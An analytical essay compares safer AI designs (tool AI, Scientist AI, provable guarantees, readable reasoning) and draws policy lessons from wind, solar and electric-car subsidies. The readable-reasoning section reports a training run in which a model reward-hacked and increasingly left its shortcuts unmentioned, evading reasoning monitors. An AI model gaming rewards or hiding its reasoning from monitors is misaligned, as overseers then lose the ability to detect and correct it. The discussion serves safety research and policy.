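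This design limits the ways a system can fail. A model that predicts protein structures may get a protein wrong, but it cannot send emails or move money. Narrow systems already outperform people at games, image recognition and some kinds of scientific prediction, which is good evidence that a system can be highly capable without being general. They can have odd weaknesses outside the cases they were built for, however, and it is much less certain that a collection of them could provide most of what people hope to get from general agents.

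The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, explored that possibility in a scenario by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In the scenario, developers improve systems that assist people and limit the systems' ability to act alone, and society gets many of the benefits usually associated with artificial general intelligence. Nearly every expert interviewed for the scenario preferred this future, at least in the near term. Aguirre was one of them, so they were not a neutral sample.

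A reader of the scenario pointed out that only one of 39 respondents to an online survey of people interested in AI risk chose a ban on AI agents. The project's team replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim stage that would leave time to prepare for more powerful systems. These results are compatible, since people can prefer tool AI without wanting to ban agents. But a government that cites these experts should be aware that many of them supported tool AI as a way to delay more powerful systems.

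Tool AI gives up some speed and convenience. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and that this is a real drawback. People would have to stay involved in important decisions, which means paying for their time. Aguirre considers the trade worthwhile because people could still build more autonomous systems later, once they know how to do so safely, whereas a loss of control might be permanent.

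Tools would also leave many other risks in place. Criminals could use a capable tool to design a chemical weapon, and companies could use one to manipulate customers. Keep The Future Human proposes separate measures for these risks, including strict limits on which systems developers may release to the public.

The main objection is that users will want agents because agents do more. The essayist Gwern Branwen made this argument in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool that recommends share trades has to wait for a person to approve each one, so a firm that lets its software trade by itself will be faster. Agents may also become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. If this is right, each customer has a reason to hand over a little more control, and a company that sells only tools will lose business.

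General tools are also easy to turn into systems that pursue goals. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scientist AI* that a language model trained only to predict text does not pursue goals, but developers can easily give it goals through further training or the software around it. Customers can often do this too. A narrow tool is much harder to convert, because adding software around a protein model, for example, won't make it good at unrelated tasks such as booking flights.

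Aguirre replies that people mostly want results, such as better medicines, and that experts with good tools can deliver them. Several tools can also work together in a larger system whose steps people can monitor. This argument is persuasive where a qualified person has to take responsibility anyway, as in medicine and engineering, and scientific software is already a good market for narrow systems. It is less persuasive for routine office work, where customers pay to avoid doing the work themselves. Aguirre does not expect customers' preferences to be enough and also proposes legal limits on the most capable general agents.

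### Prediction without goals

LawZero, a non-profit that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, aims to keep generality and intelligence but remove agency in a design it calls Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues say agency comes in degrees and depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the actions available to a system. They aim for a system that is very intelligent but has few affordances and no goals of its own.

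The central component of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. An ordinary language model instead calculates which words are likely to come next, so if the internet were full of people writing that the Earth is flat, the model would learn to write it too.

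LawZero plans to avoid this by labelling the training data, a process it calls contextualization. Measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim that somebody made. For instance, it is true that the Flat Earth Society has said the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, although the claim is false. The Predictor has to use all the available evidence to estimate whether the claim is true. More posts about a flat Earth would therefore give it more evidence about the people who write them, without raising its estimate that the Earth is flat. Similarly, it would treat text in which people express ambition or a fear of death as evidence about people, rather than as something to imitate.

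The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no training signal may depend on what happens after the Predictor answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how Brazil will do in the World Cup. The player could make an accurate prediction by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly. A system rewarded for forecasting events it can influence has a similar incentive. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of past data, so it gains nothing by influencing events.

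Before the system releases an answer, it runs a safety check called a guardrail. Suppose a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The system then estimates the probability that releasing this number would cause serious harm, and compares it with the risk of giving no answer. If the probability of harm is 30%, the system withholds the answer.

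#### The safety argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-step argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The paper defines a Predictor as dangerous if it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold even with the guardrail in place.

1. The harms in question are hard to bring about. A Predictor could not cause them with a single mistake, and would have to underestimate danger again and again in ways that fit together.
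2. Few possible Predictors make such a coordinated pattern of errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that this holds even among Predictors that do equally well in training.
3. Training has no direct reason to select the dangerous ones, because it never takes the consequences of an answer into account. It could favour them only by accident.

They combine these steps in an inequality:

Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

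R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training performance, before training has favoured some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured C or R for a real system. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument is only as strong as the case that both quantities are small.

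Much of that case rests on consequence-invariance. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a number that goes up or down by one at each step, with odds that depend on the published prediction. A Predictor could in principle use its forecasts to steer the number. But up and down are otherwise interchangeable, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat them as mirror images. If it pushes the number up at −3, it must push it down equally hard at +3, and it cannot push at all at zero. It therefore cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because that would require an upward push at zero. Zero is its own mirror image, however, so the Predictor could still steer the number there, and the protection therefore depends on which symmetries the situation has.

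#### Objections and limits

A capable Predictor might develop hidden goals even though nobody rewarded them. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would have to make many coordinated errors, which should worsen its training performance or show up in the system's written explanations. They acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. The reply also seems weaker for errors on questions that rarely come up in training, because such errors would barely affect performance. In those cases, safety would depend almost entirely on dangerous Predictors being rare.

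The argument covers only dangers that arise from the Predictor itself. It leaves out deliberate misuse, attacks that use specially crafted questions, and mistakes caused by too little data. It also assumes that the data have been labelled properly, but Bengio and colleagues specify only what the labelling must achieve and don't provide a finished method.

They also admit that their guarantees do not stop anyone from making the Predictor part of an agent. A simple program could list 1,000 possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely each one is to increase a company's profits, carry out the best one, and repeat. The whole system would be pursuing a goal even if every answer were honest. LawZero plans to allow some agency, but wants to put it in separate code that people can inspect and have the Predictor check actions for harm. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access to the system would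 need to be restricted and regulated.

This admission matters for policy because a government that funded a non-agentic predictor might still get an agentic product. Only the predictor is non-agentic, and whoever builds the rest of the system can remove that safeguard by turning the whole system into an agent.

How much Scientist AI gives up is hard to estimate because nobody has published its performance at scale, but some drawbacks are predictable. The safety argument requires the Predictor to start from random settings, so its developers cannot save money by adapting an existing language model. They have to prepare a new kind of dataset, and each safety check takes extra computing power. Customers would also get a system that does not carry out tasks for them and sometimes declines to answer.

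LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*. They will serve as guardrails for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, by blocking actions that seem too likely to cause harm. This is a sensible first market because companies that use agents already have a reason to want such checks. But Scientist AI would then begin as an add-on to the dominant approach, and could make agents easier to sell. It would become a substitute only if customers later chose to use the Predictor on its own.

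### AI with mathematical guarantees

The most ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system will stay within safe limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is correct. The British research agency ARIA funds work on a similar design.

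For example, an AI system might control the water in a 100-litre tank. According to the world model, opening the inlet adds at most 5 litres a minute, and no water enters any other way. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. A small program checks the level every minute and keeps the inlet closed if the tank holds more than 95 litres, whatever command the AI system gives.

The proof is short. If the tank holds 95 litres or less, it can hold at most 100 a minute later. If it holds more than 95, the inlet is closed and the level cannot rise. So a tank that starts below 100 litres will never overflow. The proof works even if the AI system is an opaque neural network, because it depends only on the software around it.

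Even with a correct proof, the tank may overflow if rain comes in through the roof. The guarantee also makes the system cautious, since the inlet stays closed at 96 litres even when one more litre would be harmless. A larger system would similarly refuse useful actions because nobody could prove them safe.

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre says a guarantee should include the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number. Engineers already provide such figures in other safety-critical fields. Formal proofs are now possible for fairly short programs and simple properties, such as whether a person can switch a system off. Aguirre expects AI to make proofs possible for much more complex programs. That would help with the verifier, but people would still need an accurate model of the world and a good specification.

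The specification may be the hardest part. Serious harm to people is much harder to define than a tank overflowing. A definition would have to cover delayed and indirect effects, as well as harms nobody had thought of. A powerful system might also find actions that satisfied the wording but defeated its purpose. Bengio and colleagues face the same difficulty when they choose which harms their guardrail should prevent. They say that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They think an imperfect definition is enough for their system, because the system uses it only to check answers and never as a training goal.

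Supporters of guarantees can reply that they would start with settings engineers already understand well, such as electricity grids and factory equipment. A good model and a clear specification may both be available there, and operators already pay for proof that equipment is safe. This is a reasonable answer for those uses, but it does little for a general assistant, whose users may ask for almost anything. The approach therefore gives up much of the generality that makes the dominant systems attractive.

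### Readable reasoning in the dominant approach

Any alternative also has to compete with the dominant approach's safety features. Many leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or monitoring software can check it for signs of trouble. Customers get this at little extra cost, without giving up generality or the ability to act.

However, the written reasoning can be misleading. Madsen and colleagues point out that it may give a plausible reason unrelated to the calculation that produced the answer. Training can also make it less informative, as an example in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows.

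Reward hacking is when a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In one small training run, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

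If those features fairly measure how often the model took shortcuts, it took about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed about four times as many shortcuts at the end as at the start.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. But this was only one small run, and it did not produce a production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this result as a reason why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

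Models may also be able to control what they write. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist.

Readable reasoning is therefore useful but fragile, because it depends on developers choosing not to train it away. A model that is interpretable by design has some advantage, because its concepts are part of the calculation. A penalty on certain concepts might still teach it to send the same information through its unlabelled channel. Developers could look for this by measuring how much the model used that channel, whereas an omission from written reasoning leaves no such trace.

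The table compares the four designs whose reasoning people can read. The last column gives the market where buyers already have the strongest reason to pay for readable reasoning.

| Design | Safety property | Best evidence | Main cost | Nearest market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable by design | People can trace how the model reaches an output | Working language models, and errors correctly predicted from circuits | Small for readable concepts; 100–1,000 times the computing power for sparse models | Lending and medicine |
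| Narrow or tool AI | Limited scope or autonomy | Narrow systems that outperform people | Less automation and slower progress | Scientific and medical software |
| Scientist AI | No goals of its own | A mathematical argument with untested assumptions | Training from scratch; performance unknown | Guardrails for AI agents |
| Mathematical guarantees | Proof that the system stays within stated limits | Proofs for short programs and simple properties | Cautious behaviour, and use only where good models exist | Industrial control |
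| Readable reasoning (dominant approach) | People can monitor the written steps | Models that often mention their own shortcuts | Little money, but limits on how developers train | Already in use |

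## How did public support bring wind and solar power into the mainstream?

Like the safer AI designs, wind turbines and solar panels started out with advantages that few customers would pay for. Both needed decades of public support, and some governments got far more for their money than others. Denmark and the United States began supporting wind power at about the same time but got very different results, so comparing them helps in judging methods of support. The records of how solar power's costs fell as output grew are unusually good, which makes them useful for estimating how much support a new technology might need.

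### Danish and American wind turbines

The United States and Denmark both turned to wind power after the oil embargo of 1973. Garud and Karnøe contrast their approaches in *Bricolage versus breakthrough*. The Americans wanted a breakthrough and went straight for advanced designs, while the Danes improved simple machines step by step, relying on bricolage, French for making do with what is at hand.

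The US government spent about $486 million on wind research between 1974 and 1992, and set aside three-quarters of it for large turbines. NASA ran the main programme with the Department of Energy. According to *Creating Technological Momentum* (Sovacool and Sawin, 2010), electricity companies were accustomed to power plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts (MW), so officials expected them to want big turbines and expected big manufacturers to supply them. The programme aimed for machines of 3–5 MW at a time when commercial turbines produced about 0.1 MW. In 1979, nearly 90% of the money went to large aerospace and defence companies.

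Most of the resulting turbines performed badly. General Electric's 2 MW Mod-1 disturbed its neighbours with low-frequency noise and ran so briefly that it logged no operating hours, according to Gipe and Möllerström's *An overview of the history of wind turbine development* (2022). A Boeing turbine at a Californian utility was available 37% of the time, whereas a commercial turbine needs to be available more than 98% of the time. Germany's 3 MW Growian turbine failed similarly, running for only 420 hours in four years. Gipe and Möllerström blame the habits of aerospace engineering. An airliner gets several hours of maintenance for every hour in the air, but a wind turbine has to run for months with almost none.

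The Danish builders started much smaller. In 1975 a carpenter named Christian Riisager connected a home-made turbine to the grid without permission. The turbines he later sold produced 22 kilowatts (kW), about a hundredth as much as the Mod-1. Meanwhile, students and teachers at the Tvind School were building a giant turbine to show that Denmark did not need nuclear power, and they shared a smaller blade design with anyone who wanted it. Erik Grove-Nielsen, a young entrepreneur, bought the mould and began selling ready-made blades. Small firms combined the blades with gearboxes, generators and brakes that other industries already mass-produced. By 1981, 20 manufacturers in four countries had bought his blades.

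Because the firms used the same parts, they could learn from the same failures. In the autumn of 1978, two turbines with Grove-Nielsen's blades spun too fast and destroyed themselves. He stopped production and worked with two other builders to adapt a brake from a Danish turbine of the 1950s. If the rotor spun too fast, the tips of the blades turned sideways and slowed it down. By that winter, he was supplying blades with the new tips. Gipe and Möllerström think the brake may have been the most important technical reason for the success of Danish turbines.

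Public support helped this learning along. The Risø National Laboratory opened a test station in 1978, where engineers certified turbines and helped manufacturers improve them. From 1979, the government paid 30% of the price of a new turbine, and local cooperatives were among the buyers. *Introducing the lens of markets-in-the-making to transition studies* (Karnøe, Kirkegaard and Caliskan, 2022) describes a magazine that published the output and failures of every turbine in the country, so buyers could see which ones broke down.

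The Netherlands had subsidies and a test station too. But Neij and Andersen point out in *A Comparative Assessment of Wind Turbine Innovation and Diffusion Policies* (2012) that Dutch policy emphasised competition. Manufacturers received no help improving their turbines and had less contact with researchers and one another.

The two approaches competed in California, where state and federal tax breaks created a boom in wind farms in the early 1980s. In 1985, 98% of the Danish-made turbines worked properly, compared with 38% of the American ones. American firms had rushed diverse and largely untested designs to market. Some had a two-year backlog of orders, and they repaired broken turbines instead of improving the design. The demand created by the tax breaks did not by itself make the turbines reliable. When the federal subsidies expired and the market collapsed, most American manufacturers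 failed. One exception, US Windpower, survived for another decade, and most of its turbines were still in service in 2014.

The US government spent 20 times as much as Denmark on wind research between 1975 and 1988, yet by 1990 Danish manufacturers had supplied 45% of the world's turbine capacity. The cost of electricity from Danish turbines fell by 70% between 1980 and 2000. The cost of a turbine per kilowatt fell by 50% over the same period, but by only 5% in the first five years, so an official who judged the programme by its prices in 1985 might well have cancelled it.

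Danish manufacturers seem to have succeeded because they found out quickly what went wrong in the field and had help fixing it, more than because they started small. A quarter of the American research money went to small turbines, and that did not produce a viable design either. The Tvind turbine was the largest in the world when the school finished it in 1978, and it was still running in 2021. These cases suggest that governments need not always start small.

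Danish wind power needed scientific research as well as practical tinkering. *Changing the view of wind power development* argues that formal research regained its importance in Denmark and was decisive in the long run. Gipe and Möllerström agree that modern turbines are as sophisticated as those the aerospace engineers were trying to build in the 1970s. The Danish industry reached that point after years of selling simpler machines that worked.

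### Solar power's path to the mass market

The first customers for solar panels cared little about price, because almost any other source of power was worse on a satellite. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, date the move to lower-priced markets to about 1980, when uses on Earth overtook those in space. Panels on the ground did not have to be as reliable, so manufacturers could make them more cheaply. Remote sites without a grid connection were a natural market, and in the 1990s Japan subsidised rooftop panels on houses.

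Germany then created a far larger market with the Renewable Energy Act of 2000. The law guaranteed producers a price, called a feed-in tariff, for each unit of electricity they supplied to the grid. The earlier Feed-In Law had tied this payment to the retail price of electricity, but the new law fixed it for 20 years and paid more for less mature technologies, so solar power could get more than wind. A household could therefore estimate what its panels would earn before buying them.

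This brought in many new producers. The German solar industry's sales grew from €201 million in 2000 to €7 billion in 2008, according to Wesche and Hendriks (2026) in *Understanding Sustainability Transitions*. As the market expanded, manufacturers built much bigger factories, the largest of them in China. The table gives Kavlak and colleagues' estimates for a typical panel and factory worldwide.

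| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per watt (2015 dollars) | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Factory output per year | 1 MW | 13 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Thickness of the silicon | 0.5 mm | 0.3 mm | 0.18 mm |

A panel's cost per watt therefore fell by 96% in 32 years. Costs kept falling after that, and the average cost of electricity from large solar plants worldwide went from $0.38 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $0.06 in 2020.

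### How much volume a new technology needs

Analysts often describe such improvements with a learning curve. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. For solar panels, it has been about 20% since the 1970s. If a product costs $100 when manufacturers have made 1,000 units in total, it should cost $80 at 2,000 units and $64 at 4,000. In general:

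Cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

This can be rearranged to show how many doublings a new technology needs to match an established one:

*n* = ln(new technology's cost ÷ established technology's cost) ÷ −ln(1 − learning rate)

Suppose a new technology costs three times as much as the established one and has a learning rate of 20%, meaning that its cost falls by 20% each time total output doubles. Matching the established technology's price would take about 4.9 doublings (ln 3 ÷ −ln 0.8), so total output would have to grow about 30-fold. If the established technology's price halves in the meantime, the new one's cost has to fall to a sixth of its starting level, which takes about 8 doublings, or 260 times the original output.

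The answer is very sensitive to the learning rate, as the table shows for a technology that starts at three times the established price.

| Learning rate | Growth in total output needed if the established price stays the same | Growth needed if it halves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,400 times | 130,000 times |
| 20% | 30 times | 260 times |
| 30% | 8 times | 33 times |

The cost of support depends on the same figures. Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 units of a new device that costs $300, and the established product costs $100. With a 20% learning rate, a government that covered the difference on every further unit would spend about $1.1 million before the prices met. If the established product's price fell to $50 at the start, the government would spend about $5.8 million, roughly five times as much.

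A learning curve describes past improvement but does not guarantee that it will continue. Wind turbine prices rose in the 2000s because demand exceeded supply and steel and copper became more expensive. A government cannot know a new technology's learning rate in advance, and the difference between 10% and 20% could determine whether it can afford its programme.

### What made solar panels cheaper

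The learning curve shows that costs fall as output grows, but not why. Buying more panels might make them cheaper, but people also buy more panels when prices fall. A government that wants to copy the result needs to know how much of the fall in cost came from sales and how much from research.

Kavlak and colleagues wrote an equation for the cost of a solar panel, based on factors such as the price of silicon, the size of the factory and the share of sunlight the panel converts. They used it to estimate how much each factor had contributed to the fall in cost. For example, a panel that converts 13% of sunlight produces 63% more power than one that converts 8%, so the cost of making it is spread over more watts. Better conversion was the largest single factor and accounted for 23% of the fall between 1980 and 2012.

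They also grouped the factors by the kind of activity behind them. Research and development accounted for 59% of the fall, economies of scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%. Learning by doing here means small improvements from repeating routine factory work, such as breaking fewer wafers (the thin slices of silicon in a panel). Economies of scale became much more important after 2001. Bigger factories alone accounted for 36% of the fall between 2001 and 2012, up from 8% in the previous two decades.

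These percentages depend on how the analyst models costs. In a 2006 study that Kavlak and colleagues built on, Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the fall in costs between 1980 and 2001 to bigger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed only 8% to them. Nemet assumed that every cost depended on factory size. Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for costs such as labour, electricity and equipment, and treated materials separately. Both studies found that better conversion of sunlight into electricity mattered a great deal and that learning by doing mattered little.

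Kavlak and colleagues attribute about 60% of the fall in solar module costs since 1980 to policies that expanded the market, such as feed-in tariffs. That figure includes all the savings from economies of scale and learning by doing, which account for 29% of the fall, and half the savings from research, because they assume companies did half the research in expectation of sales. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the share would be about a third. The 60% is therefore a rough estimate, but even a third is substantial.

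Solar power also had help from the computer-chip industry. Until the mid-2000s, most solar manufacturers used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected, and they benefited from chip makers' knowledge of how to grow and slice silicon crystals. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry caused up to 23% of the fall in cost. Solar subsidies did not pay for those improvements, so another technology with the same subsidies might have improved more slowly.

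### Who paid, and why the support lasted

German electricity customers paid for the feed-in tariffs through their bills. Guaranteeing the price for 20 years made the policy attractive to investors but expensive to correct. A household whose panels produced 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year, at a guaranteed price of €0.50 per kilowatt-hour, would receive €40,000 over 20 years. If panels became much cheaper the following year, the government could offer new owners less, but it would still owe the first household the full amount.

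After 2006, panel prices fell so quickly that the tariffs exceeded the cost of generating solar power, and households and farmers installed far more panels than expected. This committed customers to paying more for the electricity than it cost to produce. But the panel purchases also helped pay for the research and larger factories that made later panels cheaper, including for countries that had contributed nothing.

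Denmark was still subsidizing wind power decades after the first turbines went on sale. The subsidies rose to 3–4 billion kroner a year between 2013 and 2018, or roughly 500–700 kroner per inhabitant. Politicians who wanted to cut them could point to the extra charge on people's bills.

Germany's support for renewable power began with some luck. Parliament had rejected several earlier proposals before it passed the Feed-In Law in 1990, while the government was preoccupied with reunification. Few people expected the law to have much effect. By the time the utilities tried to have its payments cut in 1997, there were enough turbine owners, manufacturers and workers to help defeat them. This coalition grew as more people earned money from renewable power. In 2010 the established utilities produced only 6.5% of it, and most of the income went to newcomers such as households, farmers and local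 energy companies.

In Denmark, right-wing governments repeatedly tried to cut support for wind power, and left-wing coalitions restored it. Karnøe and colleagues give several reasons why the support survived. The turbine owners' association opposed overly generous subsidies, fearing that large profits would discredit wind power. The government phased out the subsidy for buying turbines by 1989 and relied more on payments for electricity, which rewarded turbines that worked. Later, it made developers bid against one another for the lowest subsidy. When a new government attacked the cost of wind power after 2015, the Confederation of Danish Industry, a former opponent, defended it because Danish companies now led the market.

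Wind and solar power made up 70% of Denmark's electricity production in 2024, according to the Danish Energy Agency. Karnøe (2012), in *How disruptive is wind power?*, attributes the Danish path to an accumulation of experiments and political struggles rather than "grand political initiatives". Governments contributed a great deal, often without knowing what their support would lead to.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

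A kilowatt-hour from a wind turbine runs a washing machine as well as one from a coal plant. Wind power varies with the weather, and the German law had to require utilities to buy it, but households did not need to change anything. Because the electricity was the same, a feed-in tariff was easy to design, since a meter could measure exactly what the public was paying for.

AI systems do not produce anything as uniform as electricity. Customers will notice the difference between a prediction from a non-agentic system and a finished task. Paying a fixed amount per answer would also reward developers for producing more answers, whether or not they were useful or safe. The closest equivalent to a feed-in tariff would be a payment for a narrow task with a result that people can check, such as reading a medical scan correctly. Designs that replace only one part of a larger system, such as Scientist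 AI used as a guardrail, may also be easier to pay for this way.

Solar panels and early Danish turbines were small enough to build in large numbers. A typical solar factory in 2012 made over three million panels a year, and a bad batch cost little relative to the size of the industry. Copying a finished AI model, by contrast, is almost free and teaches its developers very little. Developers learn by training new models and seeing how customers use the old ones. The number of copies sold is a poor measure of that experience, so the solar learning rate doesn't carry over directly to AI.

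Still, a government could fund many small interpretable models for the price of one leading system. This would give developers more chances to learn and avoid the American mistake of building a few giant prototypes that customers had not asked for. The main objection is that AI systems gain abilities as they grow, so success with a small model may be weak evidence that a large one would work. Guide Labs found that the penalty for using readable concepts did not grow with model size, which is encouraging, but other designs would need their own evidence.

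The biggest difference between energy and AI is how fast the dominant approach improves. Coal and nuclear plants were improving slowly, and renewable power still took about three decades to supply close to half of Germany's electricity. Suppose a safer AI design starts at three times its rival's price, its total output doubles every year, and each doubling cuts its price by 20%. If the rival's price stays the same, the safer design catches up in about five years. If the rival's price falls by 10% a year, catching up takes more than nine years and about 640 times the original output. If the rival's price falls by 20% a year, the safer design never catches up.

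A safer AI design would benefit from sharing chips and software with the dominant approach, much as solar manufacturers benefited from wafers that chip makers had rejected. But improvements to the shared chips and software would also make the dominant approach cheaper, so they would not close the cost gap on their own.

Wind and solar power also benefited from the support of different countries at different times. California bought Danish turbines when Denmark's own market was small, and Chinese factories supplied panels to meet demand that German feed-in tariffs had helped create. No single government had to fund all of the technologies' development, and governments did not have to coordinate closely. AI software is easier to export than turbines, so a design that succeeded in one country's hospitals could spread quickly. But each country would have to accept the others' evidence of safety,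 which is harder to check than the output of a solar panel.

The Danish system for sharing failures may be the easiest part to copy. A government that subsidised safer AI could require developers to test their systems at a public laboratory and publish what went wrong in use, much as the turbine magazine did. Companies might object to revealing weaknesses to competitors, but the government could offer the subsidy in return. If the supposedly safer systems failed as often as the others, officials and customers would also find out before the programme grew large.

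## Why did battery cars succeed where other supported vehicles failed?

Governments have supported many kinds of cleaner vehicle, and most have had less success than wind and solar power. Battery cars largely failed in the 1990s and succeeded about 15 years later, after manufacturers of phones, laptops and hybrid cars had paid for much better batteries. Hydrogen cars are still rare. They had no such help, and they also needed a new network of filling stations before anyone could sensibly buy one.

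### The European experiments of the 1990s

Strategic niche management had its first large test in European transport. In *Experimenting for Sustainable Transport*, Hoogma, Kemp and colleagues (2002) compared eight experiments, four with electric vehicles and four with new ways of sharing or coordinating transport. Only car-sharing took off. Although the researchers had helped to develop the method, they concluded that they had been "certainly over-optimistic" about it. They had expected early use to attract investment, which would improve the technology until it could leave its niche, but this feedback was far weaker than expected and seemed to take five years or more.

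On the German island of Rügen, 100 people took turns driving 60 battery cars over four years. German carmakers dominated the project and used it mainly to test components such as batteries. They learned little about how people might use an electric car. The results confirmed their low expectations and helped them justify working on other technologies, such as fuel cells.

In the French town of La Rochelle, 50 households and businesses leased electric Peugeots and Citroëns at a subsidised price. Half the users decided to buy the car they had tested. The manufacturer took this as a guide to the wider market and planned to sell 2,000 cars a year, rising to 10,000 by 2000. It sold little more than 1,000 a year. Hoogma and colleagues point out that other customers had not had the chance to drive the cars and fit them into their routines.

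The Norwegian company PIVCO designed a small electric two-seater, the City Bee. Norwegian drivers liked it, but it was too slow for Californian highways. In Norway, the car benefited from national pride and special support measures that other countries could not easily copy, a kind of niche that Hoogma and colleagues compared to a prison.

Praxitèle, a self-service rental scheme near Paris, offered 50 electric Renaults at 15 stations. The technology worked well, and membership grew from 400 to 800 in a year. But the scheme was not economically viable, and it closed. Local companies had been reluctant to encourage their employees to use something that looked temporary. The organisers also had no system for passing on what they learned to other towns, although the transport company involved planned to try again elsewhere.

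Most of the experiments stayed isolated for similar reasons. Established firms often ran them, users had little say in the design, and the organisers concentrated on whether the equipment worked. Schot and colleagues recommended linking similar experiments or expanding one until it mattered beyond its own town, but found that organisers did not usually plan for growth.

In Switzerland, by contrast, users started car-sharing themselves, financed it with low-interest loans, and cleaned and repaired the cars. The organisers expanded in stages and changed their goals as they learned. They took seven years to reach 5,000 members, but the country's largest car-sharing organisation later had 35,000. Hoogma and colleagues chose their cases to develop their theory, so the eight experiments are better evidence of how projects stall than of how often they do.

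### California's mandate and its retreat

California tried to create a much larger market by law. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, adopted a technology-forcing rule, meaning one that existing products could not meet. It required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of each large carmaker's sales of cars and light trucks from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003 (Collantes and Sperling, 2008, *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate*).

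A carmaker could instead pay $5,000 for each vehicle it failed to supply. A company that sold 100,000 cars in 2003, none of them electric, would have owed $50 million, or $500 for each car it sold. This limited the cost of the rule if the technology was not ready in time.

In 1995 a panel of experts told the California Air Resources Board (CARB) that existing batteries could not provide the range and performance drivers needed. Vergis and Mehta, in *Technology Innovation and Policy*, report that the panel expected better types, such as lithium-ion, to take another 15 years. CARB dropped its zero-emission vehicle requirements for the years before 2003, and carmakers agreed to put up to 3,750 advanced battery cars on the road by the end of 2000. In 2001 CARB let hybrids count towards part of the target that 10% of new cars be zero-emission.

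By then CARB required between 4,450 and 15,450 zero-emission vehicles from 2003, down from the roughly 100,000 envisaged in 1990. Two carmakers objected even to this lower requirement and sued. In June 2002 a federal judge blocked key parts of the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Takes Sharp Turn on Emissions*.

The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) argues that the state had tied its goals too closely to one technology and overestimated how soon it would be ready. Repeated changes to the rule then left businesses unsure what demand to expect. Vergis and Mehta add that some companies had invested too much because they expected the original rule to last. In 2002, Dixon, Porche and Kulick still judged in *Driving Emissions to Zero* that battery cars were a very expensive way to cut pollution and would probably remain so for some time.

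But the mandate did help to pay for research. American government funding for electric and hybrid vehicle programmes rose from $18 million in 1990 to $100 million in 2000. Battery developers said that the mandate had been crucial in attracting outside investors. Patents for electric vehicles had been declining slightly before 1991 but rose strongly during the decade. Vergis and Mehta caution that Japan and France had their own programmes, so nobody can say how much of this was due to California.

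### Better batteries from other markets

Much of the improvement in batteries came from consumer electronics. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for video cameras in 1991, and phone and laptop makers soon wanted them too. These customers would pay a high price for a small, light battery, which gave battery makers a reason to build factories and improve the cells long before electric cars could support a battery industry. Tesla's first car, the 2008 Roadster, ran on thousands of small cells of the type used in laptops.

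Hybrids provided another market for electric motors, electronic controls and batteries. Drivers could buy a Toyota Prius to save petrol without worrying about range or charging, and each sale paid for more experience with these parts. In 2007 an expert panel reported that the success of hybrids was giving major support to future zero-emission cars. CARB had originally insisted on cars with no emissions, and a former General Motors official thought that moving to hybrids first would have been more logical.

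According to Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, these spillovers helped bring down battery costs, and the first all-electric cars at commercial scale arrived around 2011. The 1995 panel's estimate of 15 years was about right.

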